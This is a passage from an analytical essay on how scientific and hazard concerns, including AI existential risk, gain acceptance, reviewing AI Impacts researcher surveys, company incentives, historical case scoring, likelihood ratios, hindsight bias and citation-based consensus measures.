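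Amodei comes close to conceding part of this. His strategy is a "race to the top", in which a successful company adopts good practices and competitors copy them. He admits that this works better for a company in the lead, though being ahead also speeds up the field. On this theory, what is good for Anthropic is usually good for safety, so even Amodei might find it hard to tell which motive he is acting on. Outside testing is worth having whether or not it suits the company that proposes it, but Karpf has good reason to want someone else to write the rules.

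Companies that fear regulation might want rules that burden their competitors, as Ng suspected in 2023, or might promise to police themselves to avoid stricter rules. Stanley Cohen may have signed the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA for a similar reason. The New York legislator Alex Bores complains that technology companies say one thing in public and pay lobbyists to do the opposite, and points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. Those efforts are good reason not to take OpenAI's public requests for oversight at face value, but they are weaker evidence about its researchers, who don't direct its lobbying. The *New York Times* reported in September that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the breach, which suggests that some staff were alarmed well before their managers acted.

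The evidence that the alarm is real comes from people's histories. Amodei was working on AI safety in 2016, before he had a company to promote, and Hubinger's field exists because people took the problem seriously. Continuing to build AI doesn't prove that they were insincere, because they face what Martin calls a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which each company might prefer that all of them slow down but none wants to slow down alone. An insincere executive would also call for everyone to slow down together, so such calls are weak evidence of sincerity compared with acting alone against one's own interests.

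Companies can also use the dilemma to excuse almost anything. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a reader defends Anthropic with rough numbers. If a company thinks things have an 80% chance of going well when it leads and a 60% chance when a competitor does, quitting makes a good outcome less likely. But every company can put itself at 80% and the others at 60%, and then all of them race, though most must be wrong about being the safest. Another commenter asks whether the delay is "safety-washing", a natural gap between training runs presented as a sacrifice. Outsiders can't easily tell, but Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress by January. A second postponement, with competitors catching up, would be harder to explain as publicity.

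## What surveys of AI researchers show, 2016 to 2026

Between the summer of 2022 and the fall of 2023, AI researchers began to talk about extinction in public, but their private estimates of the danger barely changed. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveyed them a few months before ChatGPT appeared and again less than a year afterwards. Both times the median answer was a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, the same as in 2016.

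So the first jump in acceptance, in the spring of 2023, seems to have changed what researchers were willing to say more than what the typical researcher believed. That conclusion is only as firm as the surveys behind it, which have serious critics.

### Three surveys with nearly the same questions

In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts sent surveys to researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal, and invited about 20,000 people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) compares the results.

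| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Median chance of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Year by which human-level AI has a 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Share wanting more priority for safety research | 49% | 68% | 70% |

To answer the question behind the 5% figure, respondents had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. They divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The 5% is the median, or middle answer, so a few very alarmed respondents can't move it much. They do raise the mean, which was 14% in 2022 and 9% in 2023.

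Each respondent also received one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023, the median answer was 5% for the probability that future AI advances would cause this, and 10% for the probability that it would happen because people could not control advanced AI. The third question, new that year, covered only the next 100 years and had a median of 5%.

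The 10% figure for extinction through loss of control is odd, because that is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction and can't be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered each question, so the answers were inconsistent as a group even though no respondent contradicted themselves. Naming a cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine. Whatever the reason, a difference of a few percentage points between two such surveys means little unless the wording is the same.

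Answers also varied widely around the median. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalyzed the 1,321 answers to the first extinction question. The mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

### Before and after ChatGPT

AI Impacts finished collecting answers for the 2022 survey on August 3, nearly four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It ran the next one from October 5 to 24, 2023, after GPT-4, the two public letters and Hinton's departure from Google. The mean probability that respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome fell between the two surveys, and the share who put it at 10% or more dropped from 48% to 38%. These results suggest that the events between the surveys did not make the typical researcher more afraid.

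Chance is unlikely to explain the drop. With 559 answers in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.48 × 0.52 ÷ 559 + 0.38 × 0.62 ÷ 2,704) ≈ 0.023,

or 2.3 percentage points, and the drop is more than four times as large. The wider choice of venues doesn't seem to explain it either, since the 2023 respondents who had published at the original two conferences had very similar opinions to the rest.

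A better explanation might be that more people quit the 2022 survey partway through. Only 73% of respondents finished it, compared with 95% in 2023, and 179 of the 738 people who started in 2022 never answered this question. If none of them would have said 10% or more, the true share in 2022 was about 36%, and there was no drop. That is an extreme assumption, but some of the missing people may well have been less worried than those who stayed. The safest conclusion would be that worry didn't rise and may or may not have fallen.

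Over the same period, researchers changed their minds a great deal about how fast AI was advancing. The date by which they gave human-level AI a 50% chance moved only one year between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years closer by 2023, from 2060 to 2047. The exact dates are unreliable, partly because they depend on how the question is worded. In 2023, half the respondents were given probabilities and asked by what year AI would have each chance of reaching human level. Their answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years. The other half were given years and asked for probabilities, and their answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that turning such answers into a single curve also takes several judgment calls. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the date was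 2116, almost 70 years later, though the two events sound nearly identical.

But the forecasts clearly moved earlier. Even the longer estimate of 34 years was shorter than the combined estimate of 37 years from 2022, and the forecast date for automating every occupation moved 48 years earlier.

The researchers had therefore noticed ChatGPT and drawn conclusions from it, but they had not concluded that AI was more dangerous. The main risk question was conditional on human-level AI existing at some point, so expecting it sooner need not change the answer. An earlier date leaves less time for safety research, which is a reason to raise the estimate, but respondents seem to have given this little weight or thought that something else offset it. Answers to the question with the 100-year limit should depend more on the expected date, but there is no 2022 figure to compare them with.

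### Were researchers hiding their concern?

These results partly fit Kuran's account of private and public preferences. Respondents had little reason to misrepresent their views in a confidential questionnaire. In 2016, the median respondent already gave a 5% chance to something like extinction. Readers of the field's public statements would not have guessed this at a time when a prominent researcher could compare the worry to overpopulation on Mars.

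The surveys don't show that the people who spoke up in 2023 had been hiding their views. AI Impacts doesn't report following the same individuals from one survey to the next. Hinton says he changed his mind, and several hundred other signatories could have done the same without moving the median of a field with tens of thousands of members. Someone who weakly believes there is a 5% risk may also stay silent without meaning to hide that opinion, because they prefer to talk about other things.

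Seniority had little effect on the estimates in 2023, so senior researchers were not much more worried than junior ones. If they were more willing to sign letters, it was probably because they had less to lose.

One question in the survey suggests why worried researchers might have felt alone. In 2022, 59% said people's concerns about future risks from AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research, and 55% still said so in 2023. A researcher surrounded by such opinions could conclude that the field found the subject silly. However, "people" could mean the general public rather than colleagues, so respondents may have had films and newspapers in mind. It would be more useful to ask researchers to guess what share of their colleagues would give extinction at least a 5% chance, and compare the guesses with the real share.

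### A change that came earlier

The clearest change in researchers' opinions about safety happened before ChatGPT was released. In 2016, 49% of respondents thought society should give AI safety research more priority. By the summer of 2022, 68% did. Only 167 people answered the question in 2016 and 263 in 2022, but the rise is about four times its standard error. The rise to 70% in 2023 could easily be due to chance.

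Respondents compared the priority they wanted safety research to have with its current priority. Safety research grew between 2016 and 2022, so the percentages probably understate the growth in how much of it they wanted. But it is easy to say that society should do more of something worthwhile, and AI Impacts defined safety research broadly, as research aimed mainly at minimizing the risks of AI systems.

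Other answers moved in the same direction. AI Impacts summarized Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI system may do exactly what it was asked and still produce something nobody wanted. Respondents in 2022 rated this problem more important and more difficult than respondents in 2016 had. In 2023, 54% called it very important or among the most important problems in the field. Most still didn't think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems, which is roughly how someone would answer if they took the worry seriously but thought it premature. The median estimate of the chance of an extremely good outcome also halved between 2016 and 2022.

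So private opinion was already becoming more favorable to safety work while public discussion was still awkward. The risk estimates didn't follow a trend. In a similar 2019 survey, which Grace and colleagues cite, 524 authors from the same two conferences gave a median probability of 2% for an extremely bad outcome, lower than in 2016 or 2022.

### Why an open question gives a different picture

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London asked AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk, meaning human extinction or something comparable. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) see this result as a corrective to the attention such risks receive in the media and in policy. The study used 4,260 responses, more than the 2023 AI Impacts survey.

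The same person could honestly produce both results, though they look incompatible. Suppose a researcher gives AI a 5% chance of causing extinction one day and is certain that it is spreading false information now. Asked what worries her most, she may well say false information, because it is already happening. She would probably name extinction if she multiplied each harm's probability by its severity, but few people decide what to worry about that way.

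AI Impacts' own survey had a similar result. In 2023 respondents rated how much concern 11 possible developments deserved over the next 30 years. False information came first, with 86% calling for substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals was seventh when ranked by extreme concern. These respondents came from the same sample that gave a median probability of 5% for extinction, so the two surveys could differ without having reached different kinds of researcher.

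Asking respondents to name one worry in their own words also spreads the answers thinly. The UCL team sorted them into about 50 categories, of which the most common was malicious use, at 10.6%, followed by misuse at 9.9%, misinformation at 8.8% and jobs at 7.1%. Another 4% named alignment and control, which overlaps with existential risk because arguments that AI could cause extinction usually involve losing control of it. Existential risk was therefore a minority's main worry, but its 3% is less small when compared with the 10.6% for the most common answer.

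O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than as potential superintelligence. Answers to the open question aren't enough to support that by themselves, because they show what people put first, not what they think possible. AI Impacts' median has the opposite weakness, since a person can assign 5% to something and hardly ever think about it. Whether the concern had reached the highest level of acceptance by 2024 depends on the measure. Judging by AI Impacts' respondents, more than half of the field thought an extremely bad outcome was at least 5% likely, but very few made it their priority.

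Many AI researchers are both worried and optimistic. In the UCL survey, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of these optimists put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at 5% or more. Bao and colleagues surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and classed 41% as ambivalent, meaning they saw both high risks and high benefits. The UCL team describes this survey as more robust than most.

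### Did the questions suggest the answers?

The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), objected that AI Impacts had framed many of its questions from the perspective of people who already feared extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues say the 2023 survey treated researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and that asking for a probability of extinction excludes other ways of thinking about risk. They also note that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk.

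AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods replies that the survey tests several wordings on randomly chosen groups, and that every wording produced a median of 5% or 10%. Half of the respondents answered questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction. The *FAQ* also says there has been little incentive to please funders, because money for such surveys was easy to find. Open Philanthropy, which funded early work on mirror life, was one of the project's two funders.

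The reply deals with small changes of wording, but all the versions still mention extinction and ask for a number. A respondent who had never considered the subject might pick 5% to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". AI Impacts answers that someone who meant one in a million would more naturally enter 0% or 1%. That seems right, but some evidence suggests that the format matters a great deal. In a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, members of the public gave estimates nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as the chance of dying by lightning. Nobody seems to have tried this on AI researchers, who may be less easily swayed because they are used to working with probabilities.

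In the same study, Karger and colleagues asked people to spend more effort on their forecasts. The AI experts' median forecast for the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, while the median for superforecasters, who have strong records on other questions, was 0.38%. The AI experts' figure is close to AI Impacts' results, which suggests that those results aren't purely a product of the questionnaire. The superforecasters' lower figure is a reminder that researchers' opinions can be wrong even when a survey measures them accurately.

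### Who answered

About 85% of the people whom AI Impacts invited in 2023 did not take part. If worried researchers were more willing to answer, the estimates are too high. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey at Harvard, shows how large such an effect can be. People who had chosen to attend an event on the subject gave a mean of 50.5% on nearly the same question before the event began. The audience was not made up of AI researchers, and the wording and answer format differed, so self-selection explains only part of the gap.

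AI Impacts points out that a 15% response rate is normal for a survey of this size, but a normal response rate can still produce a biased sample. Its other replies are better. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts paid people to take part, which should attract some who had no interest in the subject. Only 10.3% of respondents said that the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines particularly interested them. Among those who had given the subject little or very little thought, the median estimate of the chance of extinction was still 5%.

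That last result is strong evidence that AI safety enthusiasts did not produce the median. It is also a reason to interpret the median cautiously, because many respondents had hardly thought about the question. Those who had thought about it more gave somewhat higher estimates.

AI Impacts also compared respondents with people who didn't respond. Women responded at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the field. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also less likely to respond, but those who did gave higher estimates of the risk, so the two biases partly cancel out.

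None of this rules out a modest bias, which would be enough to change the headline median. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If fewer than about 49% of the people who didn't respond would have said the same, the median for everyone invited would fall below 5%. It might then be 2% or 3%, which is still a striking estimate for the end of humanity. The median would be close to zero only if the people who didn't respond had very different views from those who did.

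Nonresponse is a worse problem for the UCL survey. Its team reports a response rate of 7.6%, but this counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 people in the final analysis were about 4% of the 99,516 invited, and the team offered no payment. Nonresponse bias affects comparisons over time less than it affects either survey's results for a single year. If the same kinds of people ignored the AI Impacts survey in 2022 and 2023, the bias would be similar in both years, and the absence of a rise would still be informative.

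### After 2023

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that many, though highly skilled in machine learning, had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Field found two polarized camps and traced part of the disagreement to how much each expert knew of those ideas. A single survey can't establish whether this is because the arguments persuade people who read them or because only people who are already worried read them.

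In a survey of 475 AAAI members about the direction of the field, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities, and 77% put an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing such AI directly. Doubts about scaling help explain why some researchers see little urgency. The 77% figure reflects members' priorities and is weak evidence of how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

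In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a much larger change. More than half of the researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. For comparison, AI Impacts asked in 2023 what rate of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed, and 39% faster progress.

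A rise from 35% to more than half would be the biggest change in any of these surveys, but the two figures can't be compared until the new survey's sample, response rate and exact wording can be checked. AI Impacts told its respondents to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, which removes the fear of falling behind a rival. In the 2026 polls of the American public, support for slowing down varied by more than 20 percentage points, partly because their wording differed in ways like this.

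Language models' answers would be a bad substitute for a survey of researchers. Kauk put AI Impacts' first extinction question to 241 language models in November 2026. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than researchers give. Almost a fifth of the models' explanations mentioned experts, surveys or forecasts, which suggests that the answers were partly based on what people had already published.

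AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024 and described the results as "coming soon", but Kauk was still using the 2023 answers two years later. The most recent figures from a repeated question therefore date from October 2023, almost three years before the Hugging Face breach and the employees' statement of July 2026. Surveys from before and after the first jump in acceptance show that the typical estimate of the danger did not change. There is no such pair of surveys for the second jump, so it is unknown whether the events of 2026 changed most researchers' minds or mainly made it easier to speak.

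## Which signals came before acceptance

Before 2023, a forecaster could have used at least seven kinds of signal, including surveys like the one in 2016 that found quiet concern among AI researchers. In the seven cases, the signals that best distinguished accepted ideas from failures mostly arrived at the same time as acceptance, while those that arrived years earlier distinguished them poorly. Seven cases are also far too few to measure how well any signal predicts acceptance.

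### Seven signals

Two people who read the same history should be able to give a signal the same score and the same date. A definition therefore has to name an event, and it can't depend on whether the idea later won. "Promising evidence" would fail on both counts. These definitions come closer:

- Independent evidence: a group that didn't propose the idea publishes a result in its favor, using an instrument or kind of data that was new to the debate.
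- A confirmed prediction: someone publishes a specific prediction that the prevailing view gives no reason to expect, and people outside that person's laboratory later observe it.
- A statement against interest: a respected specialist publicly gives a warning that could harm their own work, income or standing. For a factual claim, the equivalent is giving up a rival explanation that the specialist had been pursuing.
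- A narrower version: someone publishes a form of the idea that claims or asks for less than the best-known form, and that names an experiment, measurement or rule the field could carry out at once.
- A crisis: the thing in question harms people or animals, or sets off an emergency response by a government or company.
- Dedicated support: someone other than the idea's proposer pays for work to develop the idea or reduce the hazard, or holds a meeting for that purpose.
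- Private belief ahead of public speech: a confidential survey, taken before the shift, finds more support than the field's public statements suggest. Later recollections don't count.

The definition of a confirmed prediction excludes explanations of known facts, because people can always adjust a hypothesis to fit existing data. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* traces this objection to critics in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. For crises, AI Impacts cites a looser definition of a "trigger event", a shocking and highly publicized incident that vividly reveals a social problem. Nobody can tell whether an incident qualifies until the public has reacted, so it is safer to require actual harm or an emergency response.

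When several events fit a definition, the earliest one counts. Otherwise a scorer could choose whichever date gave a convenient lead time.

### Scoring the seven cases

A factual claim counts as a success here if it reaches the highest level of acceptance, when most of the field believes it. If briefly reaching the middle level were enough, cold fusion would count, because it had money and meetings in 1989. The highest level is an impractical standard for hazard concerns, because belief in the danger often goes unmeasured, so they count as successes if they reach the middle level and stay there for at least a year.

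By that standard, mirror life and AI risk are provisional successes. Scoring them as successes doesn't mean the dangers are real, and the scores could change, since recombinant DNA would have looked like a lasting success in 1975. It would be sensible to score both again on a fixed date, such as the end of 2030, and until then to calculate every result with and without them. The date used for AI risk is that of the first jump, in the spring of 2023, because the jump in the summer of 2026 is less than a year old.

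In the table, "with" marks a signal that accompanied the shift, appearing during it or less than six months before. Other entries for the successes give roughly how long before the start of the shift the signal appeared. For the two failures, a date means only that the signal appeared.

| Signal | Continental drift, 1966–67 | Prions, 1993–97 | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Mirror life, 2025 (provisional) | AI risk, 2023 (provisional) | Cold fusion (failed) | Grey goo (failed) |
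|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence | 1950s; 10 years | 1967; 26 years | No | No | No | April 1989 | No |
| Confirmed prediction | 1966; with | 1993; with | No | No | No | No | No |
| Statement against interest | 1950s; 10 years | No | July 1974; with | Dec. 2024; with | May 2023; with | No | No |
| Narrower version | 1963; 3 years | 1982; 11 years | July 1974; with | Dec. 2024; with | 2016; 7 years | March 1989 | No |
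| Crisis | No | 1988; 5 years | No | No | No | No | No |
| Dedicated support | No | By 1986; 7 years | Jan. 1973; 1 year | 2019; 6 years | 2015; 8 years | Aug. 1989 | No |
| Private belief | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | 2016; 7 years | Not measured | Not measured |

Independent evidence and confirmed predictions came before acceptance for the two successful factual claims, but for none of the hazard concerns. ChatGPT doesn't count as independent evidence here because it was evidence of how soon a danger might arrive, not of whether the danger exists. The hazard concerns gained acceptance through respected people, money and modest requests. Combining the two groups would give a larger sample but treat two different processes as one.

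Confirmed predictions probably caused much of the change in opinion about continental drift and prions, but the confirmations came too late to give a forecaster much warning. A prediction that someone is about to test can be visible earlier, as the magnetic stripe hypothesis was in 1963. A pending test is a reason to expect an answer soon, but the answer may be unfavorable, as it was for cold fusion, which dozens of laboratories were testing in April 1989.

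Statements against interest best distinguish the successes from the failures, appearing in four of the five successes and neither failure. But three of the four came during the shift toward acceptance rather than before it. In recombinant DNA and mirror life, the public warning largely caused the shift, and specialists had already been discussing the danger privately for two or three years. A forecaster who interviewed specialists might have learned of their worries much earlier than one who read their papers.

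None of the three hazard concerns needed an accident to gain acceptance. The only crisis in the table is mad cow disease, dated to Britain's 1988 ban on the suspect feed, and it probably did more to make prions famous than to increase belief in them. Dedicated support usually came early, but cold fusion, which never gained acceptance, had it too. For hazard concerns, treating support as an early signal is also partly circular, because the middle level of acceptance consists of money and meetings.

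### Likelihood ratios

All five successes had a narrower version, and so did one of the two failures, so the signal's likelihood ratio is

(5 ÷ 5) ÷ (1 ÷ 2) = 2.

If 10% of fringe ideas gain acceptance, the odds are 1 to 9. The signal doubles them to 2 to 9, and

2 ÷ (2 + 9) ≈ 18%.

So even after seeing the signal, the forecaster should expect the idea to fail more than four times out of five.

This calculation overstates how useful the signal is to a forecaster. The narrower versions of the recombinant DNA and mirror life concerns appeared at the same time as the shift, so a forecaster could have used the signal in only three of the five successes. The ratio then falls to 0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2, and the probability rises from 10% to only about 12%. Leaving out mirror life and AI risk gives a ratio that is still 2 when all signals are counted and about 1.3 when only early signals are.

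Ratios for different signals can be multiplied together only if the signals are independent, both among successes and among failures. Dedicated support appears in four of the five successes and one of the two failures, a ratio of 1.6. Multiplying this by the ratio for a narrower version of the problem would give 3.2 and raise the probability from 10% to 26%. But funders are more likely to support a problem once someone has made it workable, so multiplying the two ratios partly counts the same evidence twice.

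All five successes in the table had a narrower version, so an idea without this signal would get a ratio of zero, and its probability of success would be zero whatever the base rate. Five successes are too few to justify that certainty.

### Changing one score

Cold fusion counts as having a narrower version only because the physicist Steven Jones reported far fewer neutrons than Pons and Fleischmann and no heat. Jones worked independently, so a scorer could reasonably treat his report as a separate claim. Neither failure would then have the signal, and the ratio would be 1 ÷ 0, or infinite. Another scorer might count the desktop factories that Drexler described in 2003, which left out free-living machines, as a narrower version of grey goo. If so, both failures have the signal and the ratio is 1, which means the signal doesn't help predict acceptance.

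Statisticians often avoid infinite ratios by adding half a case to both the count with the signal and the count without it. The ratio is then 5.5 if neither failure has a narrower version, 1.8 if one does, and 1.1 if both do. With a base rate of 10%, these ratios give probabilities of 38%, 17% and 11%, and a reader could reasonably defend any of them.

The score also depends on when it is assigned. In mid-April 1989, cold fusion had independent evidence from laboratories in Texas and Georgia, but by the end of June most of that evidence no longer held up. Excluding results less than three months old would have removed this false signal, but also delayed the recognition of Eltanin-19.

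Even if everyone agreed on the scores, the sample would be too small. If a signal appears in one of the two failures, the usual 95% interval for its true rate among all failures runs from about 1% to 99%. Checking several signals also makes a chance match more likely. A signal that appears at random in five of the seven cases has a 1 in 21 chance of appearing in exactly the five successes. With seven independent signals like this, the chance that at least one separates the successes from the failures perfectly is about 29%.

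AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) had similar trouble scoring historical cases. One researcher spent about 30 minutes on each of 20 possible examples of people acting on a threat long before it arrived, and rated them on seven criteria. The high estimate of a case's score was on average 80% larger than the low one. More than half the cases had a high estimate above the best guess for the top-scoring case, the physicist Leo Szilard's efforts. All but four had a low estimate below the best guess for Asilomar, which ranked near the middle. The ranking is therefore weak evidence that any case was better than those ranked next to it.

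Whether a warning counts as a false alarm can also depend more on the scoring rules than on the facts. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 risks that critics had called false alarms. They counted a risk as a false alarm only if it had led to regulation and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the feared harm did not exist. Only four qualified, including the swine flu epidemic that the United States prepared for in 1976. About a third of the 88 were real risks, and another third were unresolved.

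Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the criteria counted many highly uncertain risks as real, for example by treating cautious official assumptions as true values. If every undecided risk turned out to be harmless, the share of false alarms could rise from 5% to nearly 40%. An undecided category is still a good idea, and mirror life and AI risk belong in it because it isn't yet known whether either danger is real.

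### Frickel and Gross on scientific movements

A theory could help where there are too few cases, by giving independent reasons to expect some signals to matter. The sociologists Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, compared the spread of new ideas to the growth of social movements, using both successes and failures. A scientific or intellectual movement, as they define it, is a collective effort to pursue a research program despite resistance from other scholars. Muehlhauser (2014), in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, lists their four propositions:

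- A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status scholars have complaints about the main tendencies of their field.
- It is more likely to succeed when its members can get key resources, such as jobs, funding and prestige.
- It is more likely to succeed when it has access to places where members can meet potential recruits, such as laboratories and conferences.
- Its success depends on presenting its ideas in ways that fit the concerns of people in the field.

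The proposition about presentation fits the table well, since narrowing an idea often makes it acceptable to people with work to protect. Berg's letter and the mirror life paper did this by leaving commercially promising research alone, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" did it by describing ordinary engineering tasks. The failure of grey goo to gain acceptance also fits the theory. Its advocates had little standing among chemists and few places to recruit them, and the idea threatened the public support that chemists wanted.

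Cold fusion is the hardest case for the theory. It had prestige, money, recruits and an appealing promise of cheap energy, but other people couldn't make it work. The theory's four propositions are about what is more or less likely, so one exception doesn't refute them. But none of them is about whether the experiments succeed, which may matter more than all four for a factual claim. Frickel told Muehlhauser that new ideas are necessary but insufficient, and that the ideas that win have champions who organize support strategically, but organized support wasn't enough for cold fusion.

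The theory fits AI risk better than it fits mirror bacteria or recombinant DNA. The movements it describes face resistance, but the warning about mirror bacteria met little, and scientists obeyed the recombinant DNA moratorium almost at once. The people who raised these two concerns also had no long-standing complaint against their fields. Adamala and Berg had been planning to do the research they warned about. AI risk met years of ridicule, then slowly gained recruits through safety teams and conferences.

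A forecaster would also struggle to score the proposition about presentation in advance, because the clearest sign that an idea fits a field's concerns is that the field accepts it. Understanding Society's *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014) criticizes the theory more broadly for offering generalizations about helpful conditions but little detail on how particular institutions and networks produced particular changes. Frickel seems aware of these limits. He said in the interview that case studies don't produce generalizable knowledge. He wanted to identify movements systematically across many fields and decades, but had not worked out how to collect the data.

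### Hindsight

Anyone who scores these cases already knows how most of them turned out. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured how such knowledge affects judgment in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003, first published in 1975). Students in Israel read short descriptions of obscure events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. Some were first told that one of the outcomes had happened, though often it had not.

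Being told of an outcome raised the probability people gave it in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Fischhoff also expressed the effect as a likelihood ratio, which averaged 1.96. Merely knowing the outcome therefore had about the same effect as evidence with a ratio of 2, the best case for the narrower version.

The outcome the students believed in also affected which facts they thought mattered. One description mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who thought the British had won rated this fact's relevance at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 for those who thought the Gurkhas had won. Similarly, someone who knows that the warning about mirror life succeeded may notice how sensibly its authors exempted mirror-image drugs. If the warning had failed, the same person might have noticed that some of them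 had an interest in those drugs.

Trying to ignore a known outcome may not help much. Fischhoff asked other students to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, and the average effect of knowing it was still 9.2 points. When students guessed what uninformed people would say, the effect was 8.7 points.

Later replications have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one success, from 2021, with 890 participants and a medium effect, and two failures, from 2024 and 2025. Both failures also studied depressive symptoms, so they may not be independent. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people gave the actual outcome a probability of about 61% in hindsight and 50% in foresight. But people who had first answered in hindsight lowered their estimates from 59% to 49% when asked for a foresight judgment. The bias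 is probably real, and careful instructions may reduce it more than Fischhoff's first results suggested.

A better safeguard would be to give scorers only documents written before a certain date, with the names removed. This might work for an obscure dispute in soil chemistry, but it would hardly work for continental drift, because scorers would recognize the case.

### Famous cases and forgotten ones

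The cases are also a biased sample. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, gives an example from the study of economic growth. Researchers often looked at Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, which had all grown quickly while their governments controlled or repressed labor unions. Many concluded that repression helped growth. Geddes used written criteria to score repression from 1 to 4 in a much larger set of developing countries. The relationship vanished, because slow-growing countries repressed labor just as often. Geddes reexamined three well-known studies with broader samples and reached a different conclusion from the original each time.

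The narrower version could easily fail as a signal in the same way. Perhaps most ideas that last a few years acquire a modest, testable form, and historians remember only the ones that proved fruitful. Two famous failures can't rule this out. If 80% of forgotten ideas had a narrower version, successful ideas would be at most 1.25 times as likely to have one, even if every one of them did.

People who search history for examples of foresight have the same problem. In the comments on *Can we know what to do about AI*, Carl Shulman listed possible examples of people who had acted on predictions ten or more years ahead, and warned that many of them were known because of their prescience or impact.

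A list made before the outcomes were known is a better starting point. The sociologist Allan Mazur used one to study health warnings, drawing on 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 that an earlier researcher had compiled by 1977. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* reports that Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken. Warnings that came from ordinary research at a recognized scientific institution were more often true than those from government agents or citizens' groups. The amount of news coverage was unrelated to whether a warning was true. Mazur assessed whether the warnings were right, not whether scientists accepted them, and every case had been prominent enough to become a public controversy, so 18 out of 31 isn't a base rate for fringe concerns.

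Nobody knows that base rate, and it matters more than any signal in the table. A signal with a likelihood ratio of 2 raises the probability of acceptance to 2% if the base rate is 1%, to 18% if it is 10%, and to 33% if it is 20%. A forecaster would learn more by narrowing the base rate to between 5% and 10% than by finding another signal of the same strength.

One could estimate how often such concerns gain acceptance by taking every letter that raised a new hazard in a few leading journals in a given year and following each one for several decades. The result would depend strongly on the length of the follow-up. For example, a 1992 letter about mirror life by two Purdue chemists would have counted as a failure for 32 years.

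## What statistics and experiments add

Large datasets can avoid the main problem with famous cases, which is that they are chosen for how they turned out. The clearest predictor from these datasets is that biomedical subfields whose ideas stay within a small circle of collaborators are somewhat more likely to lose attention suddenly, but it is no stronger than the signals in the seven cases. None of this research deals with concerns about hazards, and most of it counts papers and citations rather than measuring what scientists believe.

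### Measuring agreement from citations

The sociologists Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman proposed a way to tell whether scientists agree without relying on an expert's opinion, in *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation* (2010). They expected researchers who are split over a question to cite mainly their own side, and the split to matter less to the pattern of citations as agreement forms. The method has five steps:

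1. Collect the papers on a question and link each one to the earlier papers it cites.
2. Build a separate network for each period, so that the periods can be compared.
3. Use a computer to sort each network into communities, groups of papers that mostly cite one another. Then calculate the network's modularity, which is the share of citations that stay within communities minus the share expected by chance.
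4. Adjust for size, because larger networks tend to have higher modularity even when researchers are no more divided.
5. Read a fall to a low, steady level as consensus.

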